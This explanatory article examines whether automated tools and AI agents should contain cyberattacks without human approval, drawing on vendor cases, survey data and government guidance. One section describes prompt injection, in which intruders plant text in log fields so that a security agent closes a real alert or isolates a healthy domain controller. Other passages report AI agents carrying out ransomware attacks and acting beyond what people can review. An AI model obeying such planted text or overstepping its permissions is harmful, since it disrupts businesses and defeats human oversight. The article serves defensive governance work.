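# Human approval and attacker speed in the containment of cyberattacks

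## Containment, approval and the two clocks being compared

In computer security, containment means limiting an intruder's reach by isolating a machine from the network, disabling an account, ending a signed-in session or blocking a network address. Security software can propose such an action and, if an organisation allows it, carry it out automatically. Many organisations require a person to approve the action first, because the software sometimes cuts off a machine, account or service that no intruder has touched. This mistake, called wrongful containment, stops real work for no benefit.

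*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. It suggests that organisations consider automating some containment, and recommends that staff keep the ability to choose and perform it manually.

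The argument about approval involves comparing two clocks. The intruder's clock starts when they first access the victim's systems, and the defender's usually starts later, at the first alert.

### An intrusion from login to encryption

The DFIR Report's *Cat's Got Your Files* (2025) reconstructs a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment to restore them. In early March 2025, an intruder logged in to a server that was exposed to the internet through Remote Desktop, the Windows tool for controlling a computer remotely. There were no failed login attempts first, so the intruder probably already had the password, perhaps from password-stealing malware or a broker who sells access. The intruder ran a few standard Windows commands, scanned the network for other machines and connected to a domain controller ten minutes after logging in.

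A domain controller holds the directory of an organisation's accounts and checks sign-ins against it. Its administrators can create accounts, change permissions and reach most of the Windows machines on the network. The intruder entered the domain controller with another stolen account, which already had administrator rights over the whole domain. The intruder then created three accounts with high privileges, passwords that would never expire and names that imitated real ones, such as "administratr". The intruder also installed a remote-access program on the domain controller as a backup way in.

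Moving from the first server to the domain controller is lateral movement, which covers the techniques adversaries use to "enter and control remote systems on a network" (MITRE, *Lateral Movement*). The breakout time is the time from first access to the first such move. The security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018, reasoning that the first machine an intruder compromises almost never holds what the intruder wants. The breakout time in this intrusion was ten minutes, compared with an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2026).

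The intruder moved more slowly after that quick start. On the sixth day they returned, browsed the shared folders on the file servers, compressed several of them and uploaded the archives to a public file-sharing site. Copying data out like this is called exfiltration, and later containment cannot reverse it. On the eighth day the intruder inspected more domain controllers and the servers that host the organisation's virtual machines. On the ninth day they deleted the backup jobs on the backup server and ran the Lynx ransomware there, then on other backup servers and on file servers. Just under 178 hours had passed since the first login. If nobody had noticed anything before the files were encrypted, that would also have been the dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected.

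The intruder used the first server throughout the attack as the base for reaching everything else. Isolating it on day two or day seven would have cut off the route the intruder was using, but the backup route on the domain controller would have remained.

The intruder could reach the domain controller in ten minutes because they arrived with administrator credentials. Other intruders have to find credentials inside the network. Airbus Protect's *The 120-Hour Threat* (2026) describes operators of the Devman 2.0 ransomware who had to extract passwords from the memory of Windows machines to get from a remote-access gateway to control of the domain.

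### Who watches for intruders, and with what tools

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and starts the response. Some SOCs are large commercial operations. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourteen-month study of a SOC at a large university, staffed by 10 to 20 part-time student analysts, two full-time analysts and two managers.

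Most of the work there was triage, the first judgement of whether an alert shows a real attack and how urgent it is. Most alerts are harmless events that match a detection rule, but an analyst has to check each one. Suppose a machine inside the university has contacted a suspicious address. The analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, and finds out which device had that internal address at the time and whose device it is. Each lookup happens in a different system. Banstola and colleagues observed that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of the time on the judgement itself.

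Many alerts come from endpoint detection and response software, which runs on each endpoint, meaning a laptop, server or other computer. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes these tools as monitoring activity on the machine, detecting abnormal behaviour and automating containment. The program that raises an alert can therefore also cut the machine off from the network, with or without an analyst's command.

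A more recent addition is the language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses which tools to call, reads the results and decides what to look up next. These agents vary widely in what they are allowed to do. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built reads an alert, performs the lookups and drafts a report, and the analyst decides what to do about it. All its tools are read-only, so a mistaken run wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network. The agents in *PocketAgents* (2026) can request actions, but separate software checks every request against a list of what that agent may ask for before anything runs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a simulation from November 2026, gives the model still more authority. It tests a policy under which the model isolates a machine at once when it rates an alert malicious with a confidence of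 at least 0.8, closes the alerts it rates benign, and passes the rest to a person. In working SOCs, according to the trade publication VentureBeat, a common pattern is for agents to do the triage while people approve containment in severe cases.

### From malicious activity to containment

Microsoft published a case that gives a time for every step in the defender's sequence. It comes from QNET, a direct-selling company that uses Microsoft's Defender software. An employee had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker's server. Defender isolated the machine automatically, so the sequence had no approval step.

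| Step | What happens | Time at QNET (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious activity | The intruder's code runs, or a stolen login succeeds | 09:23:20 |
| Alert | Detection software flags the activity | 09:23:20 |
| Triage | A person or a program works out whether the attack is real and how urgent it is | 09:23:20 to 09:25:02 |
| Proposed action | Triage ends with a specific action, here isolating the machine | 09:25:02 |
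| Approval | A person accepts or rejects the action | none |
| Execution | The command goes out | 09:25:16 |
| Containment in effect | The machine can no longer reach the network | 09:25:28 |

Approval latency is the time from when an action is proposed to when a person decides on it, including the wait before anyone sees the request and the time spent examining the evidence. Time to contain runs from a stated starting point, usually the first alert, until containment takes effect. At QNET that was 128 seconds: 102 for triage, 14 between the decision and the command, and 12 for the command to work. A ten-minute wait for approval would have made it 728 seconds. In a SOC where people do the triage by hand, the total would be longer, so removing the same ten-minute wait would save proportionally less time.

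Breakout time and time to contain also start at different points, so they can't be compared directly. Only breakout time includes the delay before the first alert. Microsoft's timeline places the opening of the malicious file sometime between 08:30 and 09:22, before either of the two detections that started the 128 seconds, so breakout time would already have been running.

A containment action can also take effect long after it is executed. When someone signs in to Microsoft's online services, each application receives a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which it uses to obtain the next access token. Ending the person's sessions cancels the refresh token, but *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warns that administrators cannot revoke the access token, which expires after an hour by default. An intruder who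 holds a fresh one may keep working for most of that hour, however promptly somebody approved the action. Microsoft has been introducing a mechanism to invalidate access tokens in near real time. Isolation is also delayed when the target machine is switched off or offline. Defender then keeps retrying for up to three days.

### What containment interrupts and how to undo it

Containment stops an intruder by blocking things that legitimate users also need. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* and *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describe the usual actions and how to reverse them. Below, "protected machines" means machines that run the endpoint software.

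| Action | What legitimate users lose | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Network access from that machine, apart from its link to the security service; staff can choose to leave e-mail and chat working | Release it from the console, or with a script if a Windows machine stops responding |
| Contain a device that lacks the endpoint software | Contact with all protected machines, which refuse its traffic | Release it from the console |
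| Block an address | Contact between protected machines and whatever device uses that address | Undo the block in the action log |
| Contain a user | Remote logins and file sharing on protected machines; the account itself stays active | Undo it in the action log; an automatic one lapses within five days |
| Disable an account | Every sign-in with that account | Re-enable the account |
| End sessions | The current sign-in to every application | The user signs in again |

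The disruption depends heavily on what the machine does. Isolating a laptop interrupts one employee's work, while isolating a server that hosts virtual machines cuts off all of them. Containing a router can disconnect everybody behind it, so Defender shows a warning before staff confirm that step. Other machines depend on domain controllers, so Microsoft blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic on them. This closes the attack's path while keeping the server working.

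Vendors disagree about whether to call these actions reversible. Microsoft tells customers that their security team can undo every automatic action. UnderDefense, which sells SOC services, classes isolating a machine and disabling an account as irreversible in *Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026) and calls for a person to approve both. Part of the disagreement is over what "reversible" means. Releasing an isolated machine restores its connection within moments, but any orders it failed to process in the meantime may be lost.

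### When a person can intervene

People can supervise containment before, during or after the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) defines the options in terms that match the field's usual vocabulary. With a human in the loop, software prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it. With a human on the loop, software acts within limits people have set, while a supervisor can veto or halt it in real time and later audits a sample of its actions. With the human out of the loop, software acts and people learn of it afterwards, if at all. Ghanem suspects that most disputes about human oversight are really about whether the speaker means a person in the loop or on it.

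When a human is on the loop, somebody still has to decide beforehand which kinds of action the software may take, and under what conditions. Pre-authorised containment runs immediately on the basis of that decision.

People use these terms more loosely in practice than Ghanem does. UnderDefense describes the person on the loop as someone who monitors and can intervene after the fact, which may be the more realistic description at machine speed. The isolation of the QNET machine was complete 26 seconds after the decision to isolate it, and nobody was likely to veto it in that time. In effect, QNET's analysts could only review the record afterwards and release the machine.

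Organisations often make this choice in a product's settings. In Defender, an alert opens an incident, which can start an automated investigation. According to Microsoft, the investigation gives each piece of evidence a verdict of malicious, suspicious or no threats found, and identifies an action for anything malicious or suspicious. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* recommends full automation, under which these actions run immediately. It also describes semi-automation, under which some of them wait for approval.

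Security vendors and some practitioners argue that organisations should let software contain a suspected attack without waiting for human approval, because intruders often reach a second machine before a person has reviewed and approved the action that would have stopped them. Others reject this inference.

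## The case for containing an attack before anyone approves

Fast intruders alone do not justify removing approval. An organisation could reasonably choose to wait if a quick intruder did little damage, or if its software often cut off the wrong servers. The full argument needs five premises:

1. An intruder's next damaging move often comes within minutes.
2. Getting a person's approval usually takes longer than that.
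3. Losses rise sharply once the intruder has spread.
4. Wrongful containment costs little, and staff can reverse it.
5. The software is nearly always right when it proposes containment.

Suppose that over a year the software proposes isolating 100 laptops, and that intruders have compromised 99 of them. If a person must approve each isolation, 99 intruders get extra time. By the first two premises, many of them will use it to reach another system, and by the third, this will be expensive. At best, the approver catches the one mistake and spares one employee an interruption, which is minor by the fourth premise. The organisation is therefore better off letting the software act at once. The example even favours approval, since it assumes that the approver catches the mistake and never rejects a correct isolation.

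The conclusion needs all five premises. For instance, waiting ten minutes for approval does little harm if the intruder would have spent the whole day browsing files. The last two premises are easier to accept for an office laptop than for a domain controller, so the argument can succeed for one machine and fail for another on the same network.

The first premise also applies after breakout. An intruder who reached a second machine before the first alert can still go on to a third or start encrypting files, and time is shortest once encryption starts. D365Hub's *Automatic disruption of ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender*, a repost of a Microsoft article, draws on dozens of ransomware cases and reports that an analyst has less than 20 minutes to respond effectively after an attacker starts deploying the ransomware. Microsoft has since written that attackers can encrypt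 thousands of devices in under five minutes. This stage illustrates the third premise most clearly, because every minute of waiting means more lost machines.

For the earlier stages of an intrusion, the evidence for the third premise is on a scale of days. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) warns that delaying a response by even one day can make an intruder much harder to evict. Of the attacks Microsoft's incident responders investigated, 39% lasted up to a week from the first sign of the intruder to the last, and another 17% lasted one to two weeks. This evidence is a reason to respond promptly, but it can't show how much harm a ten-minute wait for approval does.

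### Who makes the argument

Most of the argument's prominent advocates sell automated defence. Kevin Mandia founded the incident-response company Mandiant and has since started Armadin, which is betting on fully autonomous defence. *Speed Is a Trap* (Berrey, 2025), a critical post, quotes Mandia telling the Wall Street Journal that "you can't have a human in the loop" because a human would make the defence too slow.

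Curt Aubley is chief executive of Sevii, which sells AI agents that investigate attacks, cut off machines and clean them up. In the subtitle of *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) says it is time to take AI "off the leash". In another column, SC Media's *How autonomous defense and remediation stands up to AI cyber threats*, Aubley urges defenders to respond "as quickly as possible, without a human in the loop". But the same column has security teams review and approve any decision to isolate, restart or patch high-value systems. The software acts alone only on low-risk systems, where the fourth premise is easiest to defend.

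Tushar Badlani and Mohit Bansal have less to gain commercially, since they work in security at Figma and Webflow, which make software for designing products and building websites. In *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, Badlani and Bansal (2026) report that in their experience detection works and the alert arrives on time, but then "the response stalls, because a human has to decide what to do next". They call this delay decision latency. It is broader than approval latency because it covers everything between the alert and an authorised action, including triage, gathering context from several consoles and escalating the case to somebody senior.

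Their main example is JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig described in July 2026. A language-model agent carried out the entire attack, from exploring the network to delivering the ransom note. When one of its login attempts failed, the agent found a working alternative in 31 seconds. This is the recovery time for a single error, not a breakout time, but it suggests that defenders can't count on mistakes to slow down an automated attacker.

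Badlani and Bansal nonetheless oppose automating everything. They divide actions by how hard a mistake is to undo, and leave it to people to isolate production servers, block parts of the network and revoke the credentials of privileged accounts. They have software triage, look up information, correlate logs and draft detection rules, none of which is containment. Their article therefore makes a better case for speeding up the steps before approval than for removing approval.

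Ontinue, which monitors customers' systems and responds to attacks on their behalf, criticizes the approval step more directly. Its *Faster Detection Doesn’t Matter When Breakout Takes Seconds* points out that cutting detection from ten seconds to five achieves little if the decision still takes five minutes. An AI agent may investigate an event in seconds, but if it has to wait for somebody to click a button, "there is still a bottleneck". Ontinue proposes that people set the limits within which software acts and remain accountable for the results.

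Ontinue bases this on a median breakout time of 22 seconds, which it attributes to unnamed "recent reports". That would make the typical intruder faster than the quickest one CrowdStrike has recorded, who took 27 seconds. Ontinue's argument also makes the fifth premise harder to defend. According to Ontinue, fixed rules already handle most familiar events, and analysts spend much of their time on unfamiliar ones, where the evidence is suspicious but incomplete. Ontinue wants decisions at machine speed in those cases too, although software is most likely to be wrong in them.

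### How Microsoft's automatic attack disruption works

In November 2022, Microsoft added a feature called automatic attack disruption to its Defender software, which can contain an attack before anyone approves. The feature is separate from Defender's automated investigations, for which customers choose a level of automation. In 2023, Microsoft added the ability to contain users and turned it on by default, so an organisation that had never considered whether to require approval would get containment without approval.

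The process has three stages. First, Defender combines signals from different products into one incident. The signals come from machines, sign-ins, e-mail and cloud applications, and together they can reveal an attack that would look harmless in any one product.

An early account by Microsoft explains how this worked for ransomware. Defender calculated risk scores at three levels:

- **The whole organisation.** Defender watched for a sudden rise in alerts, and a machine-learning model then separated real ransomware attacks from harmless spikes.
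- **Groups of connected machines.** Administrators often control one machine from another, and so do intruders with stolen credentials. Defender therefore checked whether suspicious programs ran during the connection. It treated the machines and their connections as a graph, and added up weak signals from across the graph into one score.
- **A single machine.** Some intruders split their activity to avoid detection, for example by saving a file that runs only after the next restart. Defender looked for links between such events even when they were hours apart and involved different programs.

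In one attack, this version identified the ransomware when the attackers had encrypted files on 3.9% of the organisation's devices. At the time, Defender acted only once encryption was starting, and Microsoft was working on making it act earlier.

In the second stage, Defender identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls and is using to spread. In the third, it contains them with the actions described earlier. If it disables an account that exists in both the organisation's own directory and Microsoft's cloud, it disables both copies. According to Microsoft, containing a user stops even an intruder whose stolen account has the highest privileges, because each protected machine enforces the block itself.

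A medical research laboratory was among the first customers to test user containment. In August 2023, intruders used Remote Desktop to connect to one of its database servers and began extracting credentials that could have given them access to 55 other devices. Defender shut them out of all the laboratory's machines without any action by the analysts.

Microsoft has several safeguards against wrongful containment. It runs each new detector in audit mode before releasing it widely, which tests the detector's accuracy without letting it contain anything. Detectors that pass are released gradually, and specialists continue to review what they do. For containment, Microsoft requires a confidence of 99% or higher, meaning that at least 99% of the cases a detector flags should be real attacks.

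Customers can undo any action Defender takes, and a yellow banner on the incident page shows when it has taken one. They can also exclude accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment, though Microsoft advises against this because exclusions weaken the protection. Organisations have most reason to exclude their most critical systems, such as domain controllers, which are also the systems intruders have most reason to attack.

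### What Microsoft's figures measure

Microsoft has published two confidence thresholds for automatic containment by Defender. An undated Microsoft article, which draws on the company's 2024 threat report, puts the threshold above 99.99%. The technical documentation puts it at 99%, which would allow a hundred times as many errors. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the article refers to confidence that an attack is happening and the documentation refers to the precision of detectors. Customers can't safely use the higher figure to estimate how often Defender will contain the wrong machine.

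The same article reports that attack disruption stops ransomware in three minutes on average. It does not specify when those three minutes begin, and Microsoft's published cases use several different starting points.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ransomware attack | Not stated | Attack halted | 3 minutes |
| Multinational company, early 2024 | Microsoft recognises the attack | Disruption begins | Within 2 minutes |
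| Shipping company, February 2025 | First observation | Disruption | 14 minutes |
| Shipping company, February 2025 | Encryption begins | Encryption stops | 68 seconds |
| QNET | First alert | Containment in effect | 128 seconds |

In the shipping company's case, the response took 14 minutes from the first observation, longer than the intruder in the Lynx case needed to reach a domain controller. Microsoft describes the attack as "stopped in under two minutes", but counts only from the start of encryption. It credits the company's investment in security for the outcome but doesn't specify how much of the response was automatic.

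The multinational's case comes closest to a comparison between having attack disruption and not having it. The company used Defender on its employees' devices and a competitor's product on its servers. Attackers tried to encrypt about 2,100 devices and 1,000 servers, in two waves. In the first wave, Defender protected more than 2,000 devices and held the attackers off for about three hours. In the second, it protected over 99% of the devices, while the attackers encrypted every server that relied on the competitor's product. The result is impressive, but this was not a controlled test. Servers and employees' devices differ in how intruders reach them and in how valuable they are, the two products may have differed in much besides automatic containment, and Microsoft chose which case to publish.

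Microsoft, citing internal data, reported that disruption had saved 91% of targeted devices from attempted encryption in 2023. None of the figures here comes from an outside test. The three-minute average also covers only attacks that Defender halted, not any it missed. Some of the marketing is careless, too. The article with the 99.99% threshold includes the claim that a customer's likelihood of having files encrypted fell by 300%, although a likelihood cannot fall by more than 100%.

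Microsoft's newer material strengthens the first premise more than the fifth. Microsoft (2026) writes in the opening statement of its latest *Digital Defense Report* that AI has compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes". In its summary of the report, Microsoft tells organisations to prepare for attackers and defenders who increasingly work at machine speed, and argues that combining signals from different systems reveals attacks that would otherwise stay hidden. Better detection would make automatic containment more accurate, but a general argument for it can't replace a measured error rate.

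### Attacks outside working hours

Intruders can choose to act at night or on a weekend, when the person who must approve containment may be asleep. An organisation that approves requests within two minutes on a Tuesday afternoon might take hours on a Sunday morning. An average approval time can therefore be misleading, because intruders can time their attacks for the longest delays.

Vendors stress round-the-clock protection, and Microsoft advertises that its attack disruption works even when the security team is offline. This matters most for small organisations and for managed service providers, the companies that run computer systems for many clients. IT Brief New Zealand reports that these providers are under pressure to watch more clients without hiring at the same rate, and still to respond quickly when an intruder takes over an account outside office hours.

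The hour also affects how much harm a mistake does. Wrongly isolating an office laptop at three in the morning probably inconveniences nobody, which strengthens the fourth premise. But wrongly isolating a server that processes orders overnight stops its work, and there may be nobody around to notice the error and release the server.

The timing argument is a strong reason to let software act when no approver is available, but a much weaker reason to remove approval while analysts are at their desks. An organisation could also cover the hours without an approver by paying to staff its SOC day and night.

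### AI agents that act on accounts and laptops

Several companies now sell agents that contain an attack without asking anyone first. Many of these agents focus on online accounts, where an intruder with a stolen password needs no malicious software and can look like an ordinary user.

Blackpoint Cyber (2026) launched an agent on 8 July that contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. It takes under two minutes on average, and its fastest containment took 21 seconds. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, a machine-learning filter first separates likely attacks from harmless events. The agent then looks for patterns such as a suspicious login or a new inbox rule like those intruders create when they take over an e-mail account. If its confidence is high enough, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends the active sessions and records its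 reasoning. It passes less certain cases to a human analyst, with its reasoning.

Before Blackpoint Cyber let the agent act alone, it ran the agent alongside its analysts until the agent's recommendations consistently matched their judgement. This is evidence for the fifth premise, but the company's two announcements, published on the same day, give different figures for how much data the agent learned from. One refers to nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches, and the other to millions of accounts and thousands of breaches. Neither gives the rate at which the agent suspends the wrong account.

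Pondurance, another security provider, announced a similar service for Microsoft 365. According to BriefGlance's *Pondurance Launches Autonomous AI-Powered SOC to Slash Threat Containment Time*, the service acts without human help to end sessions, revoke tokens and make the user register again for multi-factor authentication, the extra check that follows a password. Pondurance promised this would cut containment time by 90%.

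Sevii's agents also repair the machine. In the example Aubley gave in SecurityWeek's *Sevii Targets AI-Speed Attacks With Preemptive Autonomous Defense*, an alert suggests that somebody has compromised an employee's laptop and is using the employee's account to log in to unfamiliar systems. The agents investigate whether the alert is genuine. If it is, they isolate the laptop, disable the account, end its sessions and force a password reset. They then connect to the laptop, remove the malicious programs and settings, lift the isolation and watch for further trouble before handing the machine back.

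The whole process typically takes two to fifteen minutes. If the agents are right, this supports the fourth premise, because the employee soon has a working laptop again. But the process also makes mistakes more serious, because an agent that misjudges the alert may delete legitimate software as well as interrupt the connection.

Sevii's customers can require a person to trigger the response. SecurityWeek reporter Kevin Townsend dismisses this option as a "marketing comforter" that defeats the purpose of a fast defence. Aubley told the magazine that today's governance policies may require a human trigger, but that people could not have kept up with the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

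Acting first can also give analysts time to investigate. In *Detect respond and escalate preventing further compromise for account hijacks*, Leddy and Belle describe how software from their employer, Darktrace, responded to an intruder who had hijacked an account to embezzle money. The automatic response kept the intruder from exploiting the account further while the customer's security team investigated in more depth. On this view, people still examine the evidence and can reverse the decision, but only after the intruder has lost access.

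## The case for a human decision before disruptive containment

Darktrace's software acted first and left people to examine the evidence afterwards. Many practitioners want a person to examine the evidence and decide before software takes any action that could stop a business or injure someone. They are happy to let software investigate freely and at full speed, since searching a log disrupts nobody. But disabling the account that processes a shop's payments may stop its sales.

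This position leaves much of the work to machines. In a column for CIO.com, *The case for keeping humans at the helm* (2026), security leaders reject the "fully autonomous SOC" but want automation to gather evidence, correlate alerts and run well-understood response procedures. The decisions they reserve for analysts are mostly about alerts, such as whether one is harmless. They fear that software will close an alert that was the first sign of a breach, which is a different mistake from containing a system wrongly.

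VentureBeat recommends that a human approve containment, an arrangement it calls "bounded autonomy". It advises security teams to specify which kinds of alert need human review regardless of the software's confidence level.

Government agencies in five countries similarly want a person to approve an AI agent's high-impact actions beforehand. They say so in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, and with their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

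### What security staff delegate today

Tines, which sells software for automating security work, surveyed 70 security leaders and practitioners. It published the results in *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), a sponsored article on Cybersecurity Dive. Of the respondents, 64% used AI to detect threats and 26% used it to contain them.

The second figure probably overstates how many respondents let AI contain an attack on its own, because some may have AI prepare an action that a person then approves. Only 9%, about six people, described their AI as heavily integrated and free to act on some decisions. But 91% planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027, so few seem to regard the present division of work between people and AI as permanent. Tines cautions that the answers are self-reported and describe these respondents, not the industry.

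### What the approver knows

Suppose a database fails at two in the morning. The engineer on call connects from home with an administrator account, moves between several servers through Remote Desktop and deletes a backup job that is blocking the repair. The intruder in the Lynx case did much the same. The logs of the two events may look alike, and they don't record the phone call that woke the engineer. An analyst who knows about the failure, or who calls the engineer, can find out within a minute whether the activity is legitimate. The CIO.com column credits analysts with this kind of context, including knowledge of the business and awareness of recent changes.

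Approvers may also know what containment will break. In an example from Tines, an agent recommends disabling a service account (one used by programs rather than people) because of suspicious activity. The account supports payment processing, and a risk score can't show whether disabling it will pause a background task or prevent customers from buying anything. The agent could be right about the intruder and still cause disruption the business would not have accepted.

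This weakens the argument that accurate software needs no approver. Microsoft's 99% threshold concerns whether an attack is real, and even a perfect detector would not show whether stopping the attack is worth stopping the payments.

An organisation can give the software some of this knowledge, such as a maintenance calendar, the on-call rota and a list of the accounts its business depends on. That works well for payment accounts, which change slowly, but badly for emergency repairs, which may be added to the calendar late or never. The approver may not know about the repair either, especially if they are an analyst at an outside provider who watches dozens of clients. The argument supports approval by somebody who knows the business, and few such people are at work overnight.

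An approver's decision can also come too late. If an analyst needs 40 minutes to reach the owner of the payment service, an intruder with an average breakout time will already be on a second machine. Approval after 40 minutes may protect nothing once ransomware is running, but it can still protect a lot earlier in an attack. In the Lynx case, a decision several hours late would have come about a week before the encryption. Tines wants security staff and service owners to agree beforehand what happens when the approver is unavailable, so that silence doesn't become "accidental permission".

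### When one rule is wrong on every machine

An analyst who misreads an alert usually isolates one machine, but software applies the same rule to every machine it protects. If a rule mistakes a routine update of an accounting program for malware, the software can isolate thousands of machines as the update reaches them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says more generally, in a blog post reprinted by New Business, that a single failure by a poorly designed or over-privileged agent "can quickly become a serious incident", and that agents may act faster than people can meaningfully review.

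An average error rate does not measure this danger. Suppose software isolates 1,000 machines over several years and is right about 990 of them. It is 99% accurate regardless of when the ten mistakes happen or which machines they affect. If they fall on ten different days and affect ten laptops, ten employees each lose an hour or so, but if they all fall in the same minute and affect the servers that take the company's orders, the company stops trading.

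Approval ought to work well against mistakes of this kind, because the approver doesn't have to understand the faulty rule to see that a request to isolate 3,000 machines at once needs checking. But a real ransomware attack can produce the same request, and attackers can encrypt thousands of devices, possibly most of the company's machines, while the approver checks it.

One alternative is to cap how many machines the software can isolate without approval. An organisation might let it isolate up to 20 an hour, and never more than one of a group of servers that do the same job. A faulty rule would then disrupt at most 20 machines before anybody had to intervene, and the cap would not delay the response to a small intrusion. In its guidance on AI for cyber defence, ASD's ACSC (2026) recommends constraints of this general type, including restrictions on scope and limits on execution. The cap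 would make approval necessary less often, but during mass encryption the software would reach it within minutes, and the organisation would then need either a person to lift it or a rule for lifting it automatically.

### Evidence that an attacker can write

Language-model agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where a model will read it, hoping the model will treat the text as an instruction. *Careful adoption* gives the example of a phishing e-mail whose hidden instructions cause an e-mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

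An intruder can plant such text in many parts of a security log. The intruder chooses file names and the username in a failed login, and an agent investigating the alert reads both. The planted text might describe the activity as an authorised test, so that the agent closes the alert. Or it might identify a healthy domain controller as the source of the attack, so that the agent isolates it and disrupts the company. For this reason, ASD's ACSC advises organisations to put safeguards in place when they feed logs to AI systems.

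Approval is a weaker defence here than it looks, because an approver who reads only the agent's summary is relying on information that came from the intruder. The approver has to check evidence the intruder could not have written, for instance by phoning the domain controller's administrator, and that takes time.

Technical limits are more reliable than instructions to the agent. If an agent has no permission to isolate a domain controller, no planted text can make it do so. In *PocketAgents*, software enforces such limits by checking each request against a list. The NCSC also warns against relying on instructions. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the centre points out that an agent may lose important constraints during a long task when the system compresses the text it is working from.

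*Careful adoption* says that designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an intruder could plant text that leads it to act without approval.

A strict limit also blocks the agent's correct decisions. The Lynx intruder controlled a domain controller within ten minutes, and an agent with no power over that machine could only have raised the alarm. For the most important systems, limiting the software therefore usually means that a person has to act.

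### Who answers for an outage

According to the CIO.com column, boards, auditors and regulators want to see what the system did and why after an incident, to know which decisions required a person's agreement, and to have a record of every step. The column adds that litigants and regulators increasingly pursue chief information security officers personally. It argues that "the AI said so" will not hold up as a defence, and that an officer can't credibly claim to have acted reasonably if no human exercised judgement on a consequential decision.

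The column cites no ruling to that effect, and requiring human approval also carries risk. An officer would have to defend an approval rule that gave an intruder time to encrypt a hospital's records.

The NCSC's blog post holds people accountable more broadly, for the decision to deploy an agent, the access they gave it, the safeguards around it and the consequences of its operation. People settle most of this before the first alert. A named person could therefore answer for an automatic isolation by answering for the policy that allowed it, provided the organisation kept a record of what happened. Approving each action separately is probably not the only way to make somebody responsible.

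Individual approval also makes containment depend on what the approver expects to be blamed for. Approvers will hesitate too often if they expect blame only for outages, and will approve everything if they expect it only for breaches. The NCSC wants the people responsible for an agent to be "empowered and incentivised to intervene", which is harder to arrange than providing an approval button.

### Industrial systems

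The case for approval is strongest where containment could hurt somebody, as it could in operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. If software isolates one of these computers, operators may no longer be able to see the pressure in a vessel or close a valve.

*OT Incident Response*, an article by the security vendor NetWitness, contrasts plants with offices, where responders routinely isolate a machine, collect its logs and restore it. In a plant, security analysts need to work with engineers who understand the physical process before they attempt any remedy. *Containment strategies* (2026), a set of course notes from OT Security Notes, also tells responders to coordinate with operations before taking any action.

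The same notes still allow fast containment. In their decision tree, responders first check for a safety risk and, if there is one, carry out a safe shutdown. If there is none and the attack is actively spreading, they isolate immediately. Otherwise they monitor and plan. Somebody has to answer the safety question first, but an engineer could answer it for many machines before any attack begins.

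Some vendors believe they can automate containment even in industrial settings. SecurityBrief US quotes Andrea Carcano, co-founder of Nozomi Networks, as saying that traditional automation tools from office computing are not "safe or viable" there. Nozomi was announcing its own product, which blocks threats automatically in those settings.

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the FBI and the NCSC, have published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (NSA, 2025). They ask operators to limit AI's active control of industrial systems without a human in the loop, for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements. Where AI changes the logic that controls equipment, they want points at which a person can intervene, triggered, for example, by a safety threshold or a reading from another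 sensor. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

The agencies wrote this about AI that helps to run a plant. They have no separate rule for containing intruders, and they list autonomous defence among the functions of a plant's business network. But their reasons also apply to an agent that cuts off a controller, because doing so affects the physical process just as adjusting a valve does.

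### What governments ask of AI agents

Outside industrial systems, the official advice of 2026 requires approval for some actions and permits others without it. CISA (2026) released *Careful adoption* on 1 May. ASD's ACSC published its guidance on AI for cyber defence on 27 May. The Canadian, British and New Zealand centres joined it in a version posted by New Zealand's centre in August, *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (NCSC-NZ, 2026). Britain's NCSC published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

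| Guidance | Where a person comes in | What agents may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption*, ASD's ACSC and partners | Approves high-impact actions and those where errors are costly, such as system resets, traffic leaving the network or deleting critical records; also reviews requests to delete logs | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
| AI for cyber defence, ASD's ACSC | Approves "high impact or state-changing actions", and destructive or irreversible steps during recovery | Actions that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible" |
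| Interim advice from the NCSC, as reported by Turner | Oversees higher-risk uses, alongside technically enforced controls; the degree of involvement depends on the possible consequences | Tightly constrained, low-risk tasks |

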